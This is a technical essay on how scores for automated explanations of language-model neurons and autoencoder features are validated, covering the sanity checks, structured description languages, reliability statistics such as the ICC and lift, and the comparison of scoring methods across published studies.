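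The test counts any activation above zero, however faint, but this threshold is not the main explanation for the low F1. When Huang and colleagues learned the best cut-off for each neuron from separate sentences, F1 rose only to 0.60, while the random pairings rose to 0.29. However, the figures depend on the choice of strings. A rare word that GPT-3.5 listed counts as much as a common one, so 0.64 is not the precision one would find in ordinary text.

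How can an explanation with so many errors score 0.8? Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Its precision is 0.5 if the test gives the two years equal weight. In the usual sample of ten, the top texts all contain "2000", so the mistake can show only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, a competent simulator gets a perfect score. (This assumes that the top texts don't mention 2001 themselves, which texts about the year 2000 sometimes would.)

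### Two sanity checks

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, extends this point to nearly every published score, arguing that each compares two lists of numbers. One list gives the unit's activation on each input, and the other gives how well each input fits the explanation, according to a person, a model or a labelled dataset. The scores differ in the formula used to compute them from the two lists.

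To see why the formula matters, suppose a neuron in an image model is active only on pets, and the test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column of the table is intersection over union, which is the number of pictures that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
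|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The explanation "animal" gets perfect recall, and "cat" gets perfect precision. The problem with recall also affects a common human evaluation, in which people see a neuron's top inputs and judge whether the explanation fits. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that most existing evaluations only do this, and uses correlation as a sounder way to score explanations using human ratings.

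The two sanity checks turn this example into a general procedure. Both start with a correct explanation, written as a list with a 1 for each input that fits and a 0 for the rest. The Missing Labels Test changes half of the 1s to 0s at random, which makes the explanation too narrow, like one that names only one of a polysemantic unit's concepts. The Extra Labels Test adds as many false 1s as there are true ones, which makes the explanation too broad. Both changes should lower the score, and a measure passes if the drop is more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the checks on real neurons in eight settings, covering vision and language, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept exactly.

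The measures that passed both tests were Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Plain accuracy and Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, failed both. Precision scored narrow explanations too highly. Recall, balanced accuracy and AUROC scored broad explanations too highly, as did Pearson correlation when computed on a top-and-random sample.

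That list includes the usual statistics for detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding scores. The failures occur because features are rarely active. If a feature is active on one text in 1,000, and its explanation fits those texts and an equal number of inactive ones, the false alarms are about 0.1% of the inactive texts. Balanced accuracy therefore falls only from 1 to 0.9995. A detection test with 100 random inactive texts would contain no false alarms about nine times in ten. EleutherAI has experimented with harder counterexamples from texts that activate similar features, but had not fully dealt with features that are active on the same texts.

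Random labels are an artificial kind of error, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the Extra Labels Test with real categories. For each of the 1,000 output neurons of an image classifier, one per class, they replaced the class with the next broader category in a standard dictionary hierarchy. Pearson correlation fell for 99.6% of the neurons when computed on all the data. It fell for 70% when computed on top-and-random samples, which is better than the 47% with random labels but well below the passing threshold.

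Passing the tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, yet it breaks down if one adds the same constant to every activation, which doesn't change what the neuron responds to. A more demanding comparison used neurons whose function is known, mostly output neurons, and measured how consistently each formula ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. Pearson correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of a perfect 1, but only 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. The paper acknowledges that output neurons may differ from the hidden neurons that people want explained.

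### The rare neuron, worked through

The arithmetic behind the sampling problem is short. Let a neuron have activation 1 on a fraction γ of texts and 0 on the rest, and let its explanation fit those texts plus equally many others. The predictions are then 1 on a fraction 2γ, and the Pearson correlation over all texts is

r = (γ − γ × 2γ) / √[γ(1 − γ) × 2γ(1 − 2γ)] = √[(1 − 2γ) / (2(1 − γ))]

For a neuron active on one text in 1,000, this correlation is √(0.998 / 1.998), or 0.71, and it stays at about 0.71 for rarer neurons. When both the neuron and the explained concept are rare, the correlation is close to √(precision × recall), so false positives and false negatives both lower the plain Pearson correlation.

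*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* used a sample of 25 top texts and 25 random ones. All the top texts activate the neuron, so they all fit even the broad explanation. Each random text has a 0.1% chance of being a false alarm, so 25 of them will include at least one about 2.5% of the time. Otherwise, the predictions are right on all 50 texts and the correlation is exactly 1. A single false alarm would lower the correlation only to 0.96, so the average is about 0.999. In the paper's simulation, the score fell noticeably in 2.7% of runs.

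Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that researchers could keep oversampling the top texts if they corrected for it by counting each random text as representing many more texts than each top one. This is right in principle, but small samples would still give misleading scores. In 97.5% of samples with 25 random texts, the corrected score in this example would still be 1. In most of the others it would be about 0.15, because one false alarm among the 25 would represent 4% of all text. The sample would need thousands of random texts for the score to be reliably close to 0.71.

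Looking for the errors directly takes fewer texts. Huang and colleagues did this by generating strings from the explanation. They also searched a corpus, because the generated strings don't show what else activates the neuron.

Another weakness of the half-and-half sample concerns the simulator more than the explanation. OpenAI's data lists the top texts first. On that data, Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that simply predicting activity on the first five texts gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator.

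### Vague wording

All of this requires deciding whether a text fits an explanation, which is often impossible. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues quote "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover pizza toppings, all Italian food or both. Another common form is a general category followed by a narrower one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". That explanation leaves it unclear whether the neuron should be active on a question mark. If it is, a generous grader will call the explanation right and a strict one will call it wrong, and no formula can resolve their disagreement.

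Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test, so vagueness doesn't account for the low precision and recall they found. Ordinary scoring keeps those sentences. They thought that a restricted form of English might help, but that people would need training to read it, in which case an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might be better.

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a language that falls in between. It has three basic elements. A *symbol* matches an exact string, so "color" matches only "color". A *lexeme* matches the forms of a word, such as "colors" and "coloring". A *field* matches members of a category, such as "red" and "blue". A writer can put elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or restrict elements to a context. For example, a field for political titles followed by a field for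 last names describes a politician's surname after a title.

They compared these structured descriptions with ordinary ones on 100 features per layer from three autoencoders, using GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and grader, and judged the two about equally accurate. The statistical support for this is uneven. Allowing a margin of 5%, they could show that the structured descriptions were no worse on clarity for all three autoencoders, but they could show this for only one autoencoder on detection and one on responsiveness. Still, GPT-4o-mini was given only a brief definition of the language and a few examples.

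The structured descriptions were also more repeatable. When the explainer saw different samples of the same feature's texts, it produced an identical description 33.6% of the time. It did so 12.2% of the time with OpenAI's prompt and never with a prompt based on EleutherAI's. But exact matching favours short, formulaic answers, since long descriptions can mean the same thing in different words.

In a study with 24 AI experts, participants read a description of a feature, then wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. For 9 of 12 features, they separated the activating phrases from the near misses at least as well with the structured description as with the ordinary one. One feature responded to times followed by "p.m.". The ordinary description mentioned hours "in the 'p.m.' format", which one participant took to mean any time in the evening, while everyone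 who saw the structured description included "p.m." in their phrases. Structured descriptions were sometimes too terse. Given only the field "days of the week", many people wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature weakly because the feature responds to days inside full sentences.

A structured language can specify whether two conditions must hold together and whether a word has to match exactly, but not which words a category includes, so the grader still has to decide whether "rose" belongs to the field "color". Boggust and colleagues add that the syntax leaves some details unspecified, such as capitalization, and doesn't solve polysemanticity. The explanation of a highly polysemantic feature can be a long, incoherent list of alternatives.

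### The predictions a score should meet

A precise explanation and a sound formula still don't establish what a score measures. For that, Cronbach and Meehl would ask for a nomological network, which here means a set of predictions about how the score should relate to other things. Mechanistic Validity, a website on standards of evidence for claims about the insides of models, applies the idea to interpretability. It treats a construct that connects only to the data that suggested it as a re-description of those data. Its example of a well-connected construct is the induction head, a component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. That description leads to separate falsifiable predictions about how the component works with an earlier one, how the model handles repeated sequences, and how the model's error falls during training.

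An explanation written from a neuron's top texts and scored mostly on other top texts has few connections of this kind. The table lists some predictions that would help. They differ depending on what the score measures.

| Change | If the score measures the explanation's accuracy | If it measures the unit's interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Another unit's explanation replaces the right one | Falls to about chance | Stays the same |
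| The explanation becomes twice as broad | Falls | Stays the same |
| The explanation of a two-concept unit names both concepts instead of one | Rises | Stays low |
| A paraphrase with the same meaning replaces the explanation | Stays the same | Stays the same |

A measure of a unit's role in behaviour should track how the output changes when an experimenter changes the unit's activation. A measure of dictionary quality should fall when someone adds duplicate features.

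We need a theory to tell whether some relations count for or against a score. For example, scores tend to fall in later layers, which could be a bias in the score or a sign that short sentences fit later-layer features less well. Boggust and colleagues found that descriptions of these features need more elements, and more abstract ones, so one would expect the poorer fit, and the fall would then be evidence for the score. This support is modest, since a language model wrote the descriptions in both cases, and *Mechanistic Validity* warns that methods that share an assumption may agree because of it.

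The site also asks that, before collecting evidence, researchers name the measure, threshold and dataset that would count against a claim. Freiesleben similarly wants researchers to set out the network before the test. If a prediction then fails, either the score or the theory behind the prediction could be at fault. For language model benchmarks, he thinks researchers should usually suspect the test first.

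An experimenter can sometimes remove the doubt by building a feature whose correct explanation is known. Zhang and Wang did this for 80 synthetic features. They paired each correct explanation with a false one that named the same activating texts but swapped which ones activate the feature strongly and which moderately. Their three-text ranking task scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. An OpenAI-style score based on activation levels did so for 67, and yes-or-no scores such as fuzzing did so for at most 22. The yes-or-no scores fail this test if the construct includes how strongly a unit responds, but if it covers only whether the unit responds, both explanations are equally correct and the test is irrelevant to those scores.

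## Reliability of the scores

Researchers can't test whether a score falls when a bad explanation replaces a good one if the score changes just as much when nothing relevant has changed. They therefore need to assess reliability before testing the predictions that make up a nomological network. The meaning of a reliability estimate depends on what they hold fixed from one measurement to the next.

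### Three kinds of repetition

Test-retest reliability is the agreement between two runs of the same test. To measure it for an explanation score, the same grader scores the same explanation on the same texts twice. A language model grader has no memory of the first run, so any disagreement comes from randomness in the grader.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, measured retest reliability on 200 units in the middle layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. Half were neurons and half were autoencoder features. They computed a version of OpenAI's simulation score twice for each unit, with GPT-4 Turbo as the simulator. The correlation between the two runs was below 0.9, the minimum they took from a standard textbook. They suspect that random sampling in GPT-4 Turbo's answers was the cause. Their own measures compare the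 meanings of a unit's high-activation tokens without prompting a model. These measures give identical results every time, so their retest reliability is perfect, but this does not make them valid.

Parallel-form reliability is the agreement between two versions of a test that should be interchangeable. A researcher can make a second version of an explanation test by drawing new texts by the same rule, or by rewording the explanation without changing its meaning.

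Inter-rater reliability is how much different raters agree about the same material. Li and colleagues had three people rate the readability of each of their 200 units from 1 to 5. Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order every pair of units, averaged between 0.73 and 0.79 for the three pairs of raters. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.76 means two raters put 88% of pairs in the same order.

*From Input to Output* (2026), which proposes an agent that explains what a feature responds to and what it does, reports similar agreement. Two researchers independently rated the plausibility of explanations for 40 features. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865, and they agreed on whether the explanation passed for 37 of the 40 features (92.5%). The sample was chosen to include features with low, middle and high automatic scores, which makes agreement easier than with middling features alone.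 The raters agreed only 70% of the time when they classified the relation between a feature's inputs and outputs as equivalent, shifted or broken. Raters can also be language models. In *C2R* (2026), a paper on training autoencoders, scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94.

### The intraclass correlation

An ordinary correlation between two runs ignores any change that affects every unit equally. If every feature scored 0.4 lower on the second run, the correlation would still be 1. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can count such a shift as error, and it works for any number of runs:

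ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

This is the reliability formula from classical test theory, with stable differences between features in the place of true scores. Take three features, each scored on two random draws of texts:

| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Mean | Variance within the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
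| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The average variance within a feature is 0.0133. The variance of the three means is 0.09, but some of that is noise because each mean averages only two scores. Subtracting this noise, which is half of 0.0133, leaves 0.0833. The ICC is 0.0833 / (0.0833 + 0.0133), or 0.86.

Suppose the second draw had been harder and every score on it had been 0.4 lower, giving 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. The features would keep the same order, but the variance within features would rise to 0.0933 and the ICC would fall to 0.32. Another version of the ICC is unaffected by shifts that apply to every score in a draw, and gives 0.80 in both cases. That version is appropriate for ranking features within one run, but not for comparing scores from two papers, where such a shift would affect the comparison.

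The subtraction can also make an ICC estimate negative when the features' means differ by less than expected from noise alone. A share of variance cannot be negative, so a negative estimate is best read as zero.

### Four scores on two models

The largest reliability study so far is by van der Ben and colleagues. They scored features of two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, using one layer of each and between 159 and 267 features in most conditions. The scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, the measure from Puri and colleagues of whether a feature's strongest activations fall on the described concept. Gemini Flash did all the grading and, with one exception, wrote the explanations. The study varied four things, one at a time:

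- The *corpus* was the Pile (the mixed text on which the autoencoders were trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code.
- The *draw* was one of five random sets of ten texts from the 100 that activated the feature most.
- The *explainer* was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- The *paraphrase* was the original explanation or one of three rewordings.

The explainer also generated a new explanation for each new corpus or draw, since it was given different examples. The table lists the ICCs for Pythia first and Apertus second. In the study, values of 0.75 or more count as good and values below 0.5 count as poor.

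| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Rewording an explanation hardly affects its simulation or detection score, but drawing new texts changes the scores almost completely. One Pythia feature got nearly the same explanation on all five draws, something like "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729, 0.498, −0.008 and −0.177, while its detection score was 0.650 every time. Since the explanation barely changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation in simulation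 scores to the texts used for grading. Checking that repeated runs produce similar explanations would be easier than testing reliability, but this result shows that it isn't an adequate substitute.

The high paraphrase ICCs are weaker evidence of reliability than they look. All four wordings of an explanation were scored on the same texts, so texts that happened to favor a feature raised all four of its scores, and the ICC counts that as a stable difference between features. A paraphrase ICC of 0.930 therefore shows that the grader responds to meaning more than to wording, but the scores could still depend mostly on chance. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases that it graded. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC on Pythia fell from 0.860 to 0.797 for simulation and from 0.650 to 0.459 for purity, but rose slightly for detection and fuzzing.

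Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every condition and should not be used alone. But its average score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, where 0.5 is chance. If most answers are guesses, the scores cannot be reliable, even if an easier task or a better grader might produce reliable ones. The result may therefore reflect this grader and prompt more than fuzzing in general.

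### Which features come out on top

Many uses of these scores involve picking the best features rather than averaging over all of them. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared the ten highest-scoring features under different conditions. Their measure is the Jaccard index, another name for intersection over union, applied to the two lists. They divide it by the value expected from random lists:

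lift = observed Jaccard index / [k / (2N − k)]

Here k is the length of the lists and N is the number of features to choose from. With 239 features and lists of ten, the chance value is 10/468, or 0.021. A lift of 1 is no better than chance.

Across draws, the lift for simulation was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. The top ten features from two different draws had less than one feature in common on average, about what random selection would give. The lift for detection was 2.09 on Pythia and 0.99 on Apertus. Across paraphrases, the lift for simulation was 28 on Pythia and 44 on Apertus, so seven to nine of the top ten features stayed the same. This difference would matter a great deal to an auditor who picks features by score.

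The paper's claim that stable averages conceal the instability of individual features is true of detection, whose average on Pythia stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws, but not of simulation. Average simulation scores across the draws were 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081 and −0.124 on Pythia, and 0.151, 0.205, 0.459, 0.085 and −0.128 on Apertus.

These averages differ by 0.65, and the five draws rank in the same order in both models. If each feature's texts had been an independent random sample, chance differences would mostly have averaged out over 239 features, and the averages would have differed by a few hundredths. Something about each draw must have affected all the features together. One possible cause is a fixed random seed, which could have made the program select texts of the same ranks in the same order for every feature. Any tendency of the grader to give higher numbers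 to earlier texts would then raise or lower a draw's scores across all features.

For draws, the study uses the version of the ICC that counts shared shifts as error, which helps explain why the simulation figures are negative. Assuming that every feature appeared in every draw, the published averages and standard deviations can be used to estimate the ICC without these shifts. For simulation, it is about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. These estimates are positive but still low, which fits the near-random top tens, since a shared shift cannot change a ranking.

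### Was this simulation scoring?

Van der Ben and colleagues describe their simulation score as a correlation between real and predicted activations on each token, and cite OpenAI for it. But in their printed prompt, the grader receives a description and several texts and must predict "how strongly the feature would activate on each text", returning one number per text rather than one per token. The number of requests to the model is consistent with this reading. The draw experiment on Pythia used 5,970 requests for 239 features and five draws, or about five for each feature and draw, which is enough for one explanation and one request for each of the four scores.

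OpenAI's score is usually computed from 640 tokens, while the version tested here uses ten texts. OpenAI's simulator also averages over probabilities, which makes its predictions finer and more repeatable than a single written answer. The version tested here gives each text one number, so it ignores which words in the text activate the feature. The two scores share a name but are computed differently, so ICCs near zero for this version do not show that OpenAI's method is equally unreliable.

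The number of texts could account for much of the result by itself. The chance error in a correlation has a standard deviation of roughly

(1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

where r is the true correlation and n is the number of pairs. With a true correlation of 0.2 and ten texts, this is 0.96/3, or 0.32. Within each draw, the simulation scores of different features had standard deviations between 0.21 and 0.35. So if each score came from the ten texts in a draw, features that were all equally well explained could have produced the whole spread. An ICC near zero is then what one should expect. The 640 tokens in OpenAI's version are not 640 independent observations, because most are zeros and neighbouring tokens share a context, but they carry more information than ten numbers do.

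The grader may also have had a harder task, because all ten texts in a draw come from the 100 that activate the feature most. If the score used only those ten, the grader had to rank strong activations against one another, which is much harder than telling an active text from an inactive one. Consistent with this, simulation scores for Pythia on the Pile averaged 0.705 in the corpus experiment but only 0.19 over the five draws.

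Detection has a similar problem with small samples. The grader answers yes or no for each of ten activating and ten random texts, so changing one answer moves the score by 0.05. On Pythia, the standard deviation between features within a draw was between 0.05 and 0.06, so one changed answer could move a feature with an average score past about a third of the others.

Other work on sample size suggests that ten or twenty texts are far too few to tell features apart. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on how far a score can stray from the value it would have on unlimited data. For AUROC, the statistic used in this study for detection, the error stays below

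√[ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)]

with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of inputs and ρ is the fraction that fit the concept. With 20 texts, half of them fitting, the 95% limit is 0.61, which is useless for a score whose informative range is 0.5 to 1. With 200 texts it is 0.19, and a limit of 0.05 would take about 3,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical errors are smaller. It also assumes a random sample of inputs and covers only the sampling of inputs, not a grader's mistakes.

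*Beyond Top Activations* estimated the error to expect from human raters in a planned crowdsourced study of neurons in an image model. With 180 images per neuron, each labelled by three people, the expected error in the correlation would still be 20% to 25%. This was the lowest expected error achievable for about $2.20 per explanation.

### Real differences between corpora

A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret than one across draws. Some features may respond to legal language or program code and rarely activate on Wikipedia, in which case their scores should change. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a Pythia feature that the explainer labeled as product and service descriptions on the Pile, and as "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia. Its simulation score fell from 0.813 to 0.444. Because the explanation changed with the examples, the lower score may correctly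 reflect a worse explanation.

The choice of corpus also determines which features get a score. Pythia had 258 features with at least one activating text in the Pile sample and 215 in the Wikipedia sample, but only 190 were active in all four corpora. Requiring ten activating texts would have removed about half of the Apertus features.

To separate noise from real specialisation, the authors point to the Pile and C4, two corpora of general text. They report that the top ten features for simulation overlap less than chance even between these two, with a lift of 0.68. However, their appendix gives the same figure for Pythia over all four corpora together, and 0.97 for Apertus. The evidence that similar corpora disagree is therefore weaker than they suggest. The draw experiment is better evidence of noise, because all its texts come from the same corpus.

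### Dividing up the variance

The study's title claims that pipeline choices dominate the variance in scores. To support this, van der Ben and colleagues estimated how much each choice contributes and compared it with the contribution of the autoencoder's architecture, for which they scored three designs per model. These are the shares in their appendix, again with Pythia first:

| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
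|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% / 39% | 60% / 46% | 48% / 29% | 24% / 23% |
| Draw | 50% / 47% | 20% / 17% | 11% / 8% | 63% / 62% |
| Explainer | 5% / 5% | 11% / 9% | 11% / 6% | 7% / 9% |
| Paraphrase | 4% / 5% | 8% / 13% | 29% / 57% | 7% / 5% |
| Architecture | 2% / 3% | 1% / 15% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% |

The main text gives some different figures, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of the draw on simulation in Pythia. The percentages can only be shares of the variance due to the pipeline and the architecture, although the paper calls them all shares of the total variance. The paper's formula for the total also includes stable differences between features, but each column already adds up to about 100% without them.

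A more serious problem is that the comparison seems to mix two kinds of variance. Average detection scores on Pythia ranged over 0.018 across draws and 0.021 across architectures, so the two had about the same effect on the average. Yet in the table, the draw accounts for 20% of the variance and the architecture for 1%. The draw's share must therefore come mainly from changes in the scores of individual features. The study could not measure such changes across architectures, because features differ from one autoencoder to another and could not be matched, so the architecture's share reflects only differences in the averages.

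This matters because people who compare architectures compare averages. Noise in individual features largely cancels out in an average of 250, so only a shift in the average itself can mislead them. For simulation, the shift between draws (0.65) is much larger than the difference between architectures on Pythia (0.15), so the warning is justified. For detection, the variance shares overstate the problem.

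The averages from Apertus also support the warning. The BatchTopK autoencoder averaged 0.700 on detection and the Matryoshka design 0.619. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, although the text calls all the effects of architecture on Apertus small. But in the experiment on explainers, the same BatchTopK autoencoder averaged 0.617 with the same explainer, grader and corpus. Some unlisted difference between the two experiments, perhaps in which features qualified, changed the average about as much as the change of architecture did.

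The table omits the grader because it was always Gemini Flash. Van der Ben and colleagues also never repeated an identical grading, so they cannot tell how much of the variation between draws came from the texts and how much from randomness in Gemini's answers. They acknowledge that they used only one grader and one layer per model, and do not claim that their results hold for other graders, layers or autoencoders.

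### What low reliability costs

An unreliable score cannot correlate strongly with anything, including a perfect measure of the same construct. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = correlation of true scores × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Because true scores can correlate at most 1, the correlation between two measured scores can be at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. An explanation score with a reliability of 0.25 can therefore correlate at most 0.5 with a perfectly reliable measure, and at most 0.25 with a measure whose reliability is also 0.25. Detection has a draw ICC of 0.178 on Pythia, which limits its correlation with even a perfectly reliable measure to 0.42. A weak correlation between two explanation scores can thus mean that they measure different things, or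 that one of them is mostly noise.

The formula also gives a minimum reliability for a measure from its correlation with another measure. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between simulation scores and human ratings of how readable a unit's inputs were. If the errors in the two measures were independent, the simulation score must have had a reliability of at least 0.70², or 0.49, and somewhat more because human ratings contain error too. That is far above the near-zero ICCs for draws, but the two results are compatible. Li and colleagues followed OpenAI's procedure more closely, and their mixture of neurons and autoencoder features probably varied more in quality, which makes differences easier to detect. They also did not redraw the texts for each unit, so chance features of the texts may have affected both the human ratings and the simulation scores.

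Averaging several measurements raises reliability, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain:

reliability of the average of m draws = mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the reliability of one draw. Solving for m gives the number of draws needed to reach a target. To get detection on Pythia from 0.178 to 0.75, a researcher would need

m = (0.75 × 0.822) / (0.178 × 0.25) = 13.9

or 14 draws. On Apertus, starting from 0.071, it would take 40.

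Fourteen draws of ten texts would require 140 texts, more than the 100 in the pool, so grading the whole pool once would make more sense. The experiments in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* came close to this, with 100 activating and 100 other texts per feature. By the same formula, ten times as many texts would raise detection's reliability to about 0.68 on Pythia and 0.43 on Apertus. These are rough guesses because part of the variation between draws came from rewriting the explanation, and more test texts would not reduce that part.

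Averaging over more draws does not help when reliability is zero, because the formula then gives zero for any number of draws. For simulation on Pythia, even a reliability of 0.036, the top of the 95% confidence interval, would require 81 draws. Comparing features only on the same draws would remove the shared shifts. The reliability estimate would then be 0.12, which implies about 22 draws. The corresponding estimate on Apertus is 0.04, which implies about 70.

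### A stability check and a reporting list

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers test their own scores before drawing conclusions from them. In their stability check, a researcher repeats the evaluation several times while varying one factor, by default the random draw, and then computes the ICC, which should be at least 0.5, and the lift for the top features, which should be at least 2. Researchers should use a score that fails either test to compare papers only with caution, if at all. Passing both tests is a minimum condition and does not make the score valid. The check is practical to run, as the five-draw experiment on Pythia took about six hours.

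The threshold for lift is too lenient for anyone who needs particular features. With 239 features and lists of ten, a lift of 2 means that two lists share fewer than one feature on average. Detection on Pythia passes this part of the check with a lift of 2.09. The number of shared features would be clearer than the lift, and a researcher could set the threshold by how many wrong picks the application can tolerate.

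They also propose a list of what every paper should report:

- the name, size and domain of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The list leaves out the grader, although changing only the simulator lowered Choi and colleagues' average score by more than a third. It also leaves out the grading prompt, and in this study readers can learn only from that prompt that "simulation" meant one number per text.

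## Agreement with other scores, human ratings and interventions

Researchers still have to compare a reliable score with other measures of the same property and with measures of different properties. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix puts these comparisons in one table of correlations.

### A matrix for neuron explanations

A full matrix needs at least two traits and two methods, with every method applied to every trait. For neuron explanations, the two traits could be how accurately an explanation describes the inputs that activate a unit and how accurately it describes the unit's effects on the model's output. Simulation, detection and human rating could each measure both.

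| Method | Accuracy about inputs | Accuracy about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A grader predicts the unit's activation on each token | A grader predicts which next tokens become more probable when an experimenter raises the unit's activation |
| Detection | A grader picks out the texts that activate the unit | A grader picks out the texts that the model wrote while the unit's activation was raised |
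| Human rating | People rate how well the explanation separates activating texts from others | People rate how well the explanation separates texts written with the change from texts written without it |

A researcher who collected all six scores for a few hundred explanations would have 15 correlations. Six are between scores that share a trait but not a method, three between scores that share a method but not a trait, and six between scores that share neither. Convergent validity requires the six same-trait correlations to be high, and discriminant validity requires them to be higher than the other nine.

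Those three can be surprisingly high, because a method adds something of its own to every score. A grader might be generous to long explanations, for example, whether it is judging inputs or effects. A simple model treats each score as a weighted sum, with the trait and the method both in standard units:

score = a × trait + b × method + error

If all the scores have the same weights, and the errors have nothing to do with one another, the correlation between two scores is

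r = a² × (correlation of the traits) + b² × (correlation of the methods)

where a trait or method correlates 1 with itself. The table assumes that the two traits correlate at 0.2 and that different methods are unrelated.

| Pair of scores | Number of pairs | Weak method effect (a = 0.8, b = 0.3) | Strong method effect (a = 0.6, b = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 6 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
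| Same method, different traits | 3 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Different trait and method | 6 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

When the method effect is strong, two scores of different traits agree better than two scores of the same trait. A reliability study would not reveal this, because a grader's tendency to score long explanations higher is as stable as the trait itself. The reliability is therefore almost the same in both columns (0.73 and 0.72).

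Nobody appears to have published a matrix like this for neuron explanations. Existing studies fill in parts of it, usually covering several methods for inputs, or one method for inputs and one for effects.

### How to read an incomplete matrix

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, faced a similar problem because nobody had designed AI benchmarks to measure every concept with every method. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, and correlated the benchmarks' rankings of the models. They then dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

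Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated with one another, as convergent validity requires. But they correlated about as strongly with scores on knowledge benchmarks, so there was little evidence that the two groups measure different things. Refusal benchmarks often had correlations near or below zero with one another, as did bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, because "bias" may cover several things that need not correlate.

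They also looked for method effects among the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. In a regression that predicted how well two benchmarks agreed, a shared answer format had a coefficient of 0.275 and a shared concept 0.138. When they defined format only by whether a language model scored the benchmark, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell slightly below zero. Two benchmarks scored by a language model therefore tended to agree regardless of the concept they tested. This is worrying for neuron explanations, where a language model computes nearly every score.

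One of their caveats also applies here. Some models are better at almost everything, which raises the correlations between all benchmarks, and the study did not remove this effect. Similarly, some units are easy to explain. A feature that is active on a single rare word will probably get a good explanation and do well on any sensible score. A sample with many such features will produce positive correlations between scores even if the scores are useless for telling harder cases apart.

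### Five scores on 800 explanations

The appendix of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* has the nearest thing to a matrix for neuron explanations. It reports five scores for the same 800 explanations, which describe autoencoder features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Llama 3.1 70B was the grader for simulation, fuzzing and detection. All five scores concern inputs, so they measure one trait by five methods. The table gives the rank correlations, which differ from the ordinary correlations by at most 0.02.

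| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

The correlations are all positive but range from 0.15 to 0.79. Simulation and surprisal share only about 2% of their variance. The pattern mostly follows whether a method depends on which tokens are active, as fuzzing and simulation do, or treats each text as a whole, as detection, embedding and surprisal do.

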